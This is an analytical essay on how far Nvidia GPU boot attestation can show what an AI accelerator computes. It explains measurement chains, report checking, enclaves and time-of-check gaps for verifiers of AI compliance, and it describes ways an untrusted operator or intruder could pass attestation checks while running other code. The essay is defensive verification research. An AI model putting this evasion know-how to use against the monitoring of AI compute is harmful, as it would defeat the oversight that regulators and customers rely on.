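# Limits of boot-time measurement for showing what an AI accelerator later computes

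## What boot measurement records and what a verifier wants to know

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for neural network arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs). Before an accelerator can do useful work it has to boot, which mostly means loading firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip itself. Recent Nvidia GPUs record what they load and can sign that record so that someone can check it remotely. Before the device uses a piece of code or configuration, it computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a *measurement*, and these measurements are the entries in the record. An *attestation report* is a signed statement of a device's identity and its measurements. The *verifier* is the party that checks the report and decides what to conclude from it.

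Suppose a data center operator gives a verifier a valid attestation report from one GPU and says that its GPUs did nothing but answer users' requests with one named model. The report shows that one genuine GPU loaded approved firmware the last time it started. The verifier still has only the operator's word for which model was in that GPU's memory, what the GPU did in the weeks since, and what the operator's other GPUs were doing.

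People who work on checking compliance with AI rules hope to learn more than a boot record shows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes chip-signed certificates to confirm that a specific model produced given text from specific inputs. The machine's components and the way it makes a boot record help explain why the record falls short of such a certificate.

### The parts of an AI server

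An AI server is a fairly ordinary computer with accelerators attached. Its main processor, the host CPU, runs the operating system and often a hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines. The GPU driver, which also runs on the host, configures the GPU, manages its memory and submits work to it. That work consists of GPU kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU's many cores and are unrelated to the host's operating-system kernel. The model is a large block of numbers, called weights, which the host software copies into the GPU's own memory.

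The GPU also contains several small control processors. Nvidia publishes little about them, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues inferred their roles from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). One of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), initializes the chip and manages its resources. On Hopper, the host's driver sends the GSP's firmware to the GPU, where a separate security processor checks Nvidia's signature on it before letting it run.

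Big models need several GPUs at once, so servers include switches that carry data between the GPUs. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Hopper system with eight GPUs and four switches. Most server boards also carry a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. Technicians can use the controller to cut the power, update firmware or work on the host as if they were sitting at it.

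Nearly all of these parts have their own firmware, and a GPU's report covers only the GPU. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the internet engineering community's vocabulary for attestation and calls a machine like this a composite device. A verifier can judge such a device only by appraising every part.

### How a device records its start-up

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same number. A digital signature ties this number to a device. The device signs the number with a private key that never leaves the device, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

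At start-up, a device using *secure boot* refuses to run any component that lacks a valid signature. A device using *measured boot* records a measurement of each component as it loads. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), secure boot halts the machine on a failure, while measured boot records the hash and continues. Measured boot alone therefore doesn't prevent malicious firmware from running, but it leaves evidence for someone else to judge later. Nvidia's data-center GPUs use both secure and measured boot.

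The evidence depends on a chain in which each component measures the next before handing over control. On a host computer, for example, code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture, measures the bootloader. The bootloader measures the operating-system kernel, and the kernel measures the GPU driver. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

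The measurements go into a protected register. On PCs and ordinary servers the register sits in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only request an update by a fixed rule:

new = hash(old, measurement)

With three components and a register that starts at zero, the sequence is:

- R1 = hash(0, bootloader)
- R2 = hash(R1, kernel)
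- R3 = hash(R2, driver)

A toy rule can stand in for the hash: multiply the old value by 3, add the measurement, and keep the last two digits. If the bootloader measures 12, the kernel 45 and the driver 78, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 81, then 21. A tampered kernel that measures 46 changes the last two values to 82 and 24. If the original kernel is loaded before the bootloader, the final value is 19. The final value therefore depends on both the contents and the order of the measured components.

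The attacker's tampered kernel also starts too late to prevent its own measurement. The bootloader added the 46 before the kernel ran its first instruction, and the register accepts only further additions. Under the toy rule, the kernel could still bring the total back to 21 by submitting 75 for the driver instead of 78. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a correcting value. The attacker's remaining option is to wipe the register, which is supposed to happen only when the whole machine restarts. However, *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reset certain TPMs while the machine kept running and then sent them the measurements of an untampered boot.

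### How a verifier checks the record

A register value doesn't show the individual measurements that produced it, so the machine also keeps a log of them. In the procedure that Lacko and Švenda describe, the verifier confirms that the signature traces back to a manufacturer it trusts, compares each log entry with the hashes of known components, and then replays the log through the update rule to check that it ends at the signed value. The known hashes, called *reference values*, are the measurements that the manufacturer or the owner of the workload says are correct. A verifier may accept any of a set of values, for instance to allow several firmware versions.

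Passing all these checks means that the recorded components were the expected ones, provided that the verifier knows what to expect. Undocumented measurements make this hard. A common Linux bootloader, systemd-boot, began measuring the kernel's start-up options in 2016, but its documentation did not mention any such measurement until 2021. A verifier who saw the extra measurement before then would have had to work out where it came from. Unmeasured components are a worse problem. Lacko and Švenda built a tool that captures every exchange between a virtual machine and its TPM, but even it cannot detect a component that was never measured, because such a component produces no event to capture.

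### Five claims

The operator's statement about its GPUs bundles together several claims that need different evidence:

1. The device is genuine.
2. Approved firmware loaded.
3. That firmware is still in control.
4. A given program ran.
5. The output came from that program.

Boot measurement bears directly on the first two only.

The evidence that the device is genuine is the signing key and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for it. This establishes the chip's make, but not that the chip is one the verifier cares about. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, for which "a healthy laptop from this manufacturer" is too weak a test. Similarly, an operator with ten thousand GPUs can produce a valid report from whichever one it chooses. The measurements do show whether the firmware they cover is approved, but "approved"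 means only that a hash is on a list, and firmware with an undiscovered flaw still matches its reference value.

Such flaws can let an attacker take control of firmware that loaded correctly, without changing its code. In the attacks that *SoK* surveys (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), the attacker uses a memory bug to corrupt data that a program relies on while running. Sometimes the corrupted data determines which instruction comes next, so fragments of legitimate code run in an order their author never intended. Sometimes the attacker changes only an ordinary variable, such as a loop counter, and the program follows a path that its code allows, but only because the variable was corrupted. In both cases the code stays the same, so hashing it again would not reveal the attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware prevents any change to GPU firmware between loading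 and the next reset, and conclude that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware." That protection is valuable against modified code, but "always" is too strong if the claim is also meant to cover unmodified code that an attacker has hijacked.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, point out that attesting a program in memory does not show that it ever started, that it finished, or that it stayed the same between the check and the run. They discuss an earlier system, SMART, which attested the code and then jumped straight to its first instruction. This guaranteed that the program started, but malware could still interrupt it and never resume it, or another device with direct access to memory could rewrite the code during the run. Boot measurements on a GPU show even less, because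 they do not include the program at all. In the start-up sequence in Nvidia's white paper, user programs are allowed to run only after the attestation check succeeds.

A program may have run without producing the output that was reported. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a reported neural network result can be false: someone made it up without running anything, ran the right program on a different device, ran it with a different model, or used other code or an incomplete run. Its remedy, like that of the 2019 paper, is a *proof of execution*. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge and names a program. A protected part of the device monitors the run and, only if the program finishes undisturbed, signs a token over the challenge, the program, its input and its output. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time on a single-core microcontroller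 of the kind found in sensors. The 2019 design targets chips with a few kilobytes of memory. Neither result carries over to a GPU with thousands of cores and a closed firmware stack.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version that needs less specialized hardware. A public program f runs in a protected environment on input x and produces output r. It then computes d = hash(x, r) and requests a report that contains both d and the measurement m of f. The verifier reads the published code, confirms that m matches it, and sees that the code commits only to its true input and output. This works only if neither the firmware nor f has been hijacked while running, because a hijacked f could compute d from any input and output. Commercial customers mostly cannot get even this level of proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the model services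 it examined from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offers such proof through its interface, although the underlying hardware is on the market.

The operator also said *only*, and good evidence for all five claims about one answer, or even a million answers, doesn't show what else the GPUs did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an operator could prove a negative by producing receipts for every workload and showing that together they use up the data center's full capacity. This requires far more evidence than a boot record can provide.

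### Who might be cheating, and what an enclave does about it

The value of this evidence depends on whom the verifier suspects. A remote intruder exploits a flaw over the network to try to take over the machine without disturbing its report. A fellow tenant rents a virtual machine on the same server and tries to access another customer's. According to Gu and colleagues, many published attacks on Nvidia GPUs assume that the attacker and victim share direct access to one GPU. Nvidia's confidential modes give each customer whole GPUs, which removes much of the opportunity for such attacks.

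The operator is the hardest adversary because it holds the administrator passwords and the keys to the building. Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, covers an attacker who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, rewrites the GPU's firmware, or pulls the card out of its slot. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside. In the opening example, the verifier is checking the operator's own statement, so it cannot rely on the simplest kind of evidence, a log signed by the operator. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) rejects such receipts for this reason.

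The industry's main defense against an untrusted operator is the *enclave*, a region of computation that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The processor blocks other software from the enclave's memory, usually encrypts that memory, measures the enclave's contents at launch, and signs a report of the measurement. Early enclaves held a single application. A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine run as an enclave, as with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and it runs ordinary software largely unchanged. Nvidia's *GPU confidential computing* extends this protection to the accelerator. The GPU blocks the host's access and exchanges protected data with a confidential virtual machine, which the mode requires.

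An enclave can support the claim about a given program, because its measurement can cover the software that serves the model. But it also adds to the *trusted computing base*, all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Gu and colleagues include the confidential virtual machine because it has full power to configure the GPU. The base also includes the chip makers' keys and firmware. An enclave's usual customer wrote the program inside it and distrusts only the host. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, distinguishes this case from one where the outsider did not write the program and must read the code to learn what an unaltered copy would do. A verifier checking an AI operator is normally in the second position.

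An enclave's measurement also doesn't cover everything that shapes its behavior. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's pre-launch audit of a service that runs AI features on private messages inside AMD and Nvidia enclaves. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system read configuration settings after taking the measurement, and an insider could have used those settings to load extra code. In another, the host supplied an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware, which could have given the host access to protected memory. In both cases, the attestation report would have passed every check. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the two flaws by restricting what the settings may contain and including the hardware description in the verified boot process.

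## Reading a GPU's attestation report

Nvidia has not published a full description of the report that its GPUs sign. The most detailed public account comes from Gu and colleagues, who attached an H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD host. They observed much of what passed between the driver and the GPU by adding logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver and intercepting the report and its certificates on their way to the checking software. For events inside the chip, they relied on Nvidia's patents, a conference talk and a forum thread, which do not always agree. When a user asked in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2* how two of the chip's security components work, Nvidia's staff replied that these are internal names that Nvidia does not document further.

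### How an H100 starts

In another thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an Nvidia engineer gave the rough order in which the security processors start:

external root of trust (if present) → Foundation Security Processor → GPU System Processor (GSP) → SEC2

The external root of trust is a Microchip controller. It manages the flash memory that holds the GPU's permanent firmware, and it checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) before the FSP runs it. The FSP's read-only boot code then checks that firmware again. SEC2, the last processor in the sequence, decrypts and verifies data from the host. Gu and colleagues could not observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2 because this happens entirely inside the chip.

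The FSP begins work as soon as the GPU has power, but the GSP has to wait for the host. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP has finished its own start-up by the time the host loads a GPU driver. Nvidia ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which makes it easier to update, and the driver gets it running in four steps:

1. The driver puts two firmware images in ordinary, unprotected host memory. One is a small loader and the other is the main GSP firmware.
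2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, its hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the loader runs.
4. The loader copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

The GPU copies each image before checking it, so a host gains nothing by altering the original afterwards. The public key, however, arrives in the same message as the signature. Anyone can make a key and sign something with it, so the check is useful only if the FSP also confirms that the key is Nvidia's. The kernel documentation does not explain how the FSP does this.

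Part of the GPU's "boot" record therefore depends on something the host did, possibly long after the GPU got power. If the signature checks work, the operator cannot make the GSP run firmware that Nvidia never signed. But the operator chooses when the GSP starts and which signed version to offer it, so two identical H100s can produce different reports that are both valid. An operator might choose an old version with a known flaw. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's design is meant to resist, but a verifier should still set its own minimum versions.

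### Checking who signed

Every H100 has its own private identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip. Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys all other copies during manufacturing. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at each full reset from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A change to the measured firmware would produce a different attestation key.

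Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia. The GPU supplies the two lowest, for the attestation key and the identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. A malicious driver could supply a fake root certificate, so the checking software discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own stored copy of Nvidia's. It then checks the signatures along the chain and queries an online Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If these checks pass, the software requests the report and checks its signature with the attestation certificate.

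The sources differ on which processor signs the report. It is SEC2 in Nvidia's patents and the FSP in the conference talk, while the engineer on the forum described a dedicated partition of the GSP. Gu and colleagues, comparing the first two accounts, consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable as long as all the processors behave correctly, but less reassuring to a verifier who wants to know whether an attacker in control of the GSP could forge a report.

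### Checking the measurements

The request for a report includes a random number, called a nonce, which the GPU has to include in what it signs, so an old report would contain the wrong number. The report follows SPDM, an industry protocol that lets devices prove their identity and report measurements. It has 64 measurement records, each with a hash, the hash's size and a field for the kind of measurement. The hashes come from hardware registers that the GPU can extend, like those in a TPM. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware in the GPU's flash memory.

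The checking software uses these two identifiers to download two Reference Integrity Manifests from Nvidia, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS. Each manifest is a signed list of acceptable measurements with its own certificate chain, which the software verifies before relying on the list. The software also checks that the two manifests do not both supply an active value for the same record number. It then compares the records in the report with the allowed values, and a single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

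Firmware can match its reference values and still be out of date. An IETF wiki page about Nvidia's download service shows a reference file for driver version 535.104.05, and Nvidia has since published release notes for its 580 series. Those notes require VBIOS version 96.00.D9.00 or later on an H100 when each confidential virtual machine has one GPU. Gu and colleagues tested a card with an older version, 96.00.61.00.01. Nvidia can revoke a reference file's certificate, which should make the check fail, but a verifier concerned about a particular flaw also needs to compare version numbers.

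A match also doesn't show what most of the records mean, because Nvidia's reference files give GPU measurements generic, numbered names. This seems to be a choice, since Nvidia explains what the records mean for its network cards. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists record 13 as a hash of the individual card's hardware configuration, and record 14 as showing whether anyone has applied a debugging token since the last reset.

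Without such a key, a failure is hard to interpret. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns customers that GPU attestation may fail with a mismatch at record 9. Google and Nvidia are working on a fix, and until it arrives customers are advised to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, since a reboot from inside doesn't help. A customer who sees this mismatch cannot tell from the record number alone whether the cause is the known bug or tampering. Nvidia's remote checking service can also make exceptions. Nertney describes a policy step at which the verifier can accept a device despite known mismatches in some measurements. A pass therefore depends on the policy applied, and an outsider should ask which policy that was.

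### What the report shows about the driver

The report contains no measurement of the driver code that runs on the host's CPU. It does contain a driver version, such as 550.90.07, and measurements of firmware that the driver loaded onto the GPU. The reference values for that firmware are in the file that Nvidia labels "driver." Readers of Nvidia's documents could easily think the report covers the driver itself. Nertney, for instance, describes attestation as a challenge to the GPU "and its associated driver, firmware, and microcode."

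A GPU's attestation report can match Nvidia's reference files even when Nvidia's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel, has been modified. A user reported this in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* after compiling and loading a modified copy of the module for an unrelated investigation. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly."

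A modified driver can load genuine firmware, keep its official version number and still get a clean report. This omission is serious for a verifier because the driver submits work to the GPU. Evidence about the driver has to come from the host, so Google Cloud separates the two checks. It tells customers to enable Secure Boot on the virtual machine, which then loads only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor, and it uses the GPU's report to check the device.

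### What the report covers and omits

| Item | In the report? | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chip | Yes, through the certificates | A genuine Nvidia GPU signed the report |
| VBIOS firmware | Yes, as hashes | Whether it matches Nvidia's reference values |
| GSP firmware and other firmware from the driver | Yes, as hashes | Whether it matches Nvidia's reference values |
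| Configuration | In part, as hashes of fuses and selected settings | Whether those settings match, but usually not what they are |
| Mode | Yes | Whether the GPU was in confidential mode, and whether debugging was possible |
| Version identifiers | Yes, as text | Which driver release and VBIOS version to look up |
| Driver code on the host | No | Only the version number |
| Application code | No | Nothing |
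| Model weights | No | Nothing |
| GPU kernels | No | Nothing |
| Prompts, training data and outputs | No | Nothing |
| Later contents of GPU memory | No | Nothing |

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* documents the results that its checking software returns. The current version has 31 detailed entries for each GPU, including the hardware model, the status of secure boot and debugging, and whether the nonce, signatures and measurements were correct. None identifies an application, a model or its inputs. One entry refers to "runtime measurements." Nvidia's description of its older verifier uses that phrase for the values in the GPU's report, as opposed to the "golden" values in the reference files, so the entry probably doesn't describe a check on running programs.

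A verifier should check the mode because a valid report doesn't imply that the GPU was in confidential mode. Nvidia's current attestation software can also collect reports from supported GPUs in ordinary mode, in which the host can read the GPU's memory. The operator's hypervisor selects the mode, and a change takes effect at the next reset. A developer variant of confidential mode keeps the encryption but turns the GPU's performance counters back on, and an observer could use these to infer something about the work in progress. A verifier that wants the full protection should reject reports from this variant.

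### Who runs the check and marks the GPU ready

In confidential mode, the GPU accepts no workloads until someone marks it as ready. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a start-up sequence in which attestation comes first, but the hardware does not enforce that order. In Nvidia's current software, a successful check does not change the GPU's state, according to the documentation. The user, or the system that manages the user's machines, has to set the ready state with a separate command. According to Nvidia's installation guide, its older verifier could set the state automatically, but only for a user who ran the tool with administrator rights. Google Cloud tells its customers to issue the command after each reboot. The ready state is therefore evidence that someone with control of the virtual machine issued the command, not that the GPU passed a check.

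The checking software normally runs inside that same virtual machine. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a local arrangement in which the software collects the report and compares the measurements there, contacting Nvidia only for reference files and revocation status. In the remote arrangement, the software sends the report to an Nvidia service, which compares the measurements and returns a signed result. The customer then applies its own policy to decide whether to use the GPU. The security firm Census Labs tried attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with H100s and Intel hosts, and found that the core steps worked as expected.

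A customer who rents a GPU has no reason to falsify its own check, but if the AI operator controls the virtual machine, the party under suspicion runs the check and sets the ready state. Nvidia's documentation for the older verifier describes options that let whoever runs the tool choose the reference files and the root certificate, and continue when a reference file's certificate is on hold. The tool also has a test mode that uses fixed GPU information and needs no GPU. These options are sensible for developers, but someone checking the operator's claims cannot accept a "success" message from an operator who can use them.

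An outside verifier should pick the nonce, obtain the signed report and certificates, and check them on its own machine. Google's version of the tool can save the evidence to a file, which someone else can verify later with the same nonce. The verifier can also accept a result signed by Nvidia's remote service, provided the result contains the verifier's nonce.

Neither method removes the dependence on Nvidia, which issues the GPU's identity, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the measurements that count as correct. Using another company's verification service helps only a little. Intel Trust Authority can verify GPUs, but even when Intel's own component does the checking, it gets the reference files and certificate status from Nvidia. For a commercial customer, this is mostly a matter of convenience. It is a bigger problem for a government that doesn't trust Nvidia or the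 country whose laws Nvidia must follow, because independent checking would not expose flawed firmware whose measurements Nvidia had published as correct.

### Later Nvidia chips and other manufacturers

Most of what Nvidia has published about confidential computing on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is about protecting data in transit. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links between GPUs and, with suitable host processors, a more direct encrypted path to the CPU. These features protect more of the machine's traffic, but they do not extend the GPU's attestation report to cover the application or the model.

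The boot order may have changed too. Gu and colleagues conclude from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the FSP starts it on Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation describes one procedure for both generations, with the FSP in charge and no role for SEC2. It associates SEC2 with Ampere, the generation before Hopper, on which the driver had to coordinate several more stages. Both accounts could be right if Blackwell chips differ from one another or support two methods, but the available evidence doesn't show whether either is the case. Red Hat (2026) describes Rubin, which follows Blackwell, as the third generation of Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing. A verifier shouldn't assume that the H100's boot order or record numbers apply to Rubin.

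Other manufacturers' accelerators are harder to compare. AMD sells both server CPUs and AI accelerators, so an AMD attestation report may not describe an accelerator. The AMD reports that appear in documents about Nvidia's GPUs come from the CPUs. On Google Cloud, a security processor in the AMD CPU signs a report on the hardware and firmware around a confidential virtual machine, which is not evidence about an AMD accelerator. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, but its guide to attesting confidential virtual machines covers only AMD and Intel host processors and Nvidia GPUs. To check a report from an AMD accelerator or a TPU, a verifier would need the manufacturer's own account of what the device measures, which key signs the result and where the reference values come from.

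## Allowing for the time between measurement and computation

An attestation report describes a device as it was when the device took its measurements. If an intruder takes over the firmware afterwards, the report doesn't change. Security engineers call the interval between checking something and relying on it the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, because the thing may change in between. A verifier judging a computation on a GPU has to keep three times apart:

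1. when the GPU measured its firmware
2. when it signed the report
3. when the computation ran

The verifier can usually pin down the time of signing, but what it wants to know depends on the other two.

### What a random challenge proves

The nonce in the verifier's request shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be weeks old. Under the definition in the IETF's draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a nonce forces the device to produce a new signature but does not require it to collect the rest of the report's contents again.

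The SPDM protocol, which Nvidia's GPUs use for their reports, has a flag that indicates whether a device may return old measurements. According to DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), a device that sets the flag to 0 may return measurements it computed at its last reset. A device that sets it to 1 must be able to recompute all its measurements without a reset, and must always return fresh ones. In this version of the protocol, the signature also covers the messages in which the device declares its capabilities, so the host cannot alter the flag unnoticed. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the capabilities of its network devices, and the list does not include fresh measurement. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published the setting for its GPUs. Until it does, a verifier should assume that the measurements date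 from start-up.

Suppose a GPU boots at 00:00 and measures approved firmware. At 00:10 an intruder takes control of that firmware without restarting the chip. The verifier sends a new nonce every hour from 01:00. Each report contains the right nonce and a valid signature, and its hashes match because they are the ones recorded at 00:00. If a customer's job runs from 01:15 to 01:45, the verifier has valid reports from shortly before and after it, but neither includes a measurement of the firmware made since the intruder took control.

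Real systems use schedules like this. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each confidential virtual machine answers a fresh challenge about every 72 minutes to prove that it "remains" in a verified state. The registers it reports hold a hash of the boot chain, including the firmware and the operating-system kernel. These checks would expose an operator who restarted the machine with different software and left it running. But "remains" is too strong, because the checks could miss an intrusion that began after boot. An operator could also restart into other software and back again between two checks, and pass both unless the verifier had some way to count restarts. *EnclaveX* (2026) makes a weaker claim about Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, that if all the measurements match, the GPU is "assumed" to be in the expected state.

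### Measuring again while the device runs

Hashing the device's live memory at each check, instead of repeating the boot record, would reveal the intruder's change if the code altered at 00:10 is still there at 01:00. An intruder who restores the original code before 01:00 would still go undetected. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for malware on small embedded devices.

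Suppose the intruder needs six minutes, and the verifier checks once an hour, at a time the intruder cannot predict. The chance that the check falls within the intrusion is about 6/60, or 10%. The chance of detecting at least one of seven such intrusions is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

Checks at random times can still be partly predictable. If the verifier picks one random minute in each clock hour, an intruder who notices a check at 01:05 knows there won't be another before 02:00. The verifier can avoid this by drawing each waiting time from an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 minutes, so that the time since the last check doesn't help predict the next one. The chance of catching a six-minute intrusion is then 1 − e^(−6/60), or 9.5%. To raise it to 95%, the verifier would have to check every two minutes on average.

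Even random timing fails if the malware detects the request early enough to erase itself before the measurement begins. The request usually arrives over a channel that the malware can watch. Checking more often doesn't help if the malware has enough warning each time.

Frequent checks also take up much of the processor's time. In an example from De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, about half a second on an 8 MHz chip. If the fastest useful intrusion takes 1 million cycles, the device can run its application for less than 1 million cycles between measurements. The application therefore gets at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of the processor's time. They add that some attacks need far fewer cycles, such as flipping one output that controls a machine.

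*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) uses timing to check that a device is free of malware. The prototype restores the device to a saved snapshot and then makes it compute a random polynomial over its fast on-chip memory, while an external timer measures how long the answer takes. To survive, malware has to move into slower storage, and the moves delay the answer. The method doesn't rely on a secret key, so it still works after an attacker has stolen the device's keys. Checking 192 kilobytes took about 10 seconds. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, roughly 400,000 times as much, although it is also a much faster chip. The verifier would need a precise timing link to the GPU and would have to interrupt the GPU's work. The test only establishes a clean state at one moment, so it doesn't show what the device computes after it goes back to work.

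### Recording when the code last changed

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues add a small circuit that records when the code last changed, instead of checking the code more often. Whenever the processor or another component with direct access to memory writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a field that software can read but not alter. An attempt to overwrite the field resets the chip. The device includes this field in the data it authenticates for the verifier.

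The verifier chooses a time t₀, the start of the period it cares about, and accepts the result only if two conditions hold:

- the code matches its reference value
- time of last change < t₀

Together these mean that the code was correct at every moment from t₀ until the report, however quickly an intruder could enter and leave. The table below applies this to the earlier timeline, with t₀ just after boot and live memory measured at 01:00.

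| What the intruder does | Boot record | Live re-measurement | Record of last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the code at 00:10 and stays | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Alters the code at 00:10 and restores it at 00:50 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Hijacks the code at 00:10 without altering it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Many small devices lack a trustworthy clock, so a second version of the design stores the verifier's challenge instead of the time. After any change to the code, the next genuine challenge replaces the stored one. If Monday's challenge is still stored on Friday, the code has not changed since Monday's exchange. The device has to authenticate each challenge, because otherwise malware could alter the code on Wednesday, restore it, and resubmit Monday's challenge.

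On the modified microcontroller, the version with a clock adds about 1.4% to both the logic and the registers, and the version without one adds 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers. Neither slows the device down. Later checks are faster if the code hasn't changed, because the device only needs to authenticate the 32-byte field, which takes about a tenth as long as measuring 4 kilobytes of code.

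The assumptions are harder to meet on a larger machine. The processor must run instructions only from a dedicated program memory, and the circuit must monitor every write to it. The attacker must not alter the hardware or induce faults in it. The circuit does not record writes to data memory, so it misses attacks that corrupt a program's data, such as the hijacking attacks described earlier. A restart also counts as a change, so the verifier needs to know when legitimate restarts and updates took place.

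### Measuring from the bottom layer up

The software that measures a running system may itself be under an attacker's control. In *Principles of Layered Attestation*, Rowe (2016) asks what an attacker must do to fool a system whose components measure each other.

In his example, a company admits a computer to its network only after a virus scan. A root of trust measures two low-level checking programs when the computer boots. Later, one of these programs checks the virus scanner and the other checks the operating-system kernel, on which the scanner depends. The scanner examines everything else. If the scan happens before the scanner is checked, an attacker who corrupted the scanner weeks earlier can make it report a clean system, then repair it before it is checked. If the scanner and kernel are checked first, the attacker must either corrupt one of them in the short time between its check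 and the scan, or have already corrupted one of the low-level checking programs.

Rowe proves a general version of this, which he calls the "recent or deep" theorem. Suppose a system measures from the bottom up, so that each component's measurer, and whatever that measurer needs in order to run properly, has already passed its own measurement. If a corrupted component still gets a good result, the attacker must have done one of two things:

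- corrupted one of those dependencies after the system measured it
- corrupted something deeper in the system

The verifier can make the first option difficult by sending a nonce to mark the start of the process and rejecting answers that take too long. The second option is difficult if deeper layers are better protected.

The theorem doesn't rule out either option. It also assumes that the root of trust is sound and that an uncorrupted measurer always recognizes a corrupted target, which Rowe presents as the best one can hope for. A real measurer that inspects only some of a program's data may miss the part an attacker changed. The theorem applies only to components that are corrupt when the system measures them, so if an intruder has already restored the original code, that measurement will not detect the intrusion.

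The verifier also needs evidence that the measurements happened in the right order. If all the components write to one shared register, a corrupted scanner can add the entries that the lower layers were supposed to make. Rowe gives each component its own register and has each layer record a signed report from the layer below before adding its own results. This still requires well-behaved components to take new measurements whenever the layer below does, which he expects to be hard to arrange on an ordinary operating system.

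A boot chain measures from the bottom up, which is the right order, but each link measures the next only once, at start-up. So "after the system measured it" means any time since boot, which could be weeks for a GPU in a data center.

### Applying these ideas to a GPU

A record of when a GPU's memory last changed would be useless for checking GPU kernels. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100 in confidential mode can fetch encrypted kernels while it works, decrypt them into its protected memory and run them there. The GPU must also constantly rewrite data in that memory, so the last change would nearly always be recent, whether or not anything was wrong. A verifier would need a list of every program loaded, which is closer to tracing execution.

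A record of the last change suits firmware better, because the GSP's firmware loads when the driver starts the GPU and should then stay the same. If Nvidia is right that its hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware, the record would mainly confirm that the protection worked. That would still help an outsider who otherwise has to rely on Nvidia's claim. It would not reveal a hijack that left the code intact.

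Some devices already keep narrower records of this kind. DMTF defines one bit for whether intrusive debugging is active now, another for whether it has been active at any time since the last reset, and a third for whether it has ever been active since the device left manufacturing mode. Nvidia's network cards report two bits for each kind of debugging token, one for "in use now" and one for "applied since the last reset." If an operator applied a token at 00:10 and stopped using it at 00:40, the second bit would still be set at 01:00. A GPU could report other specific events in the same way if its designers knew in advance which events to record.

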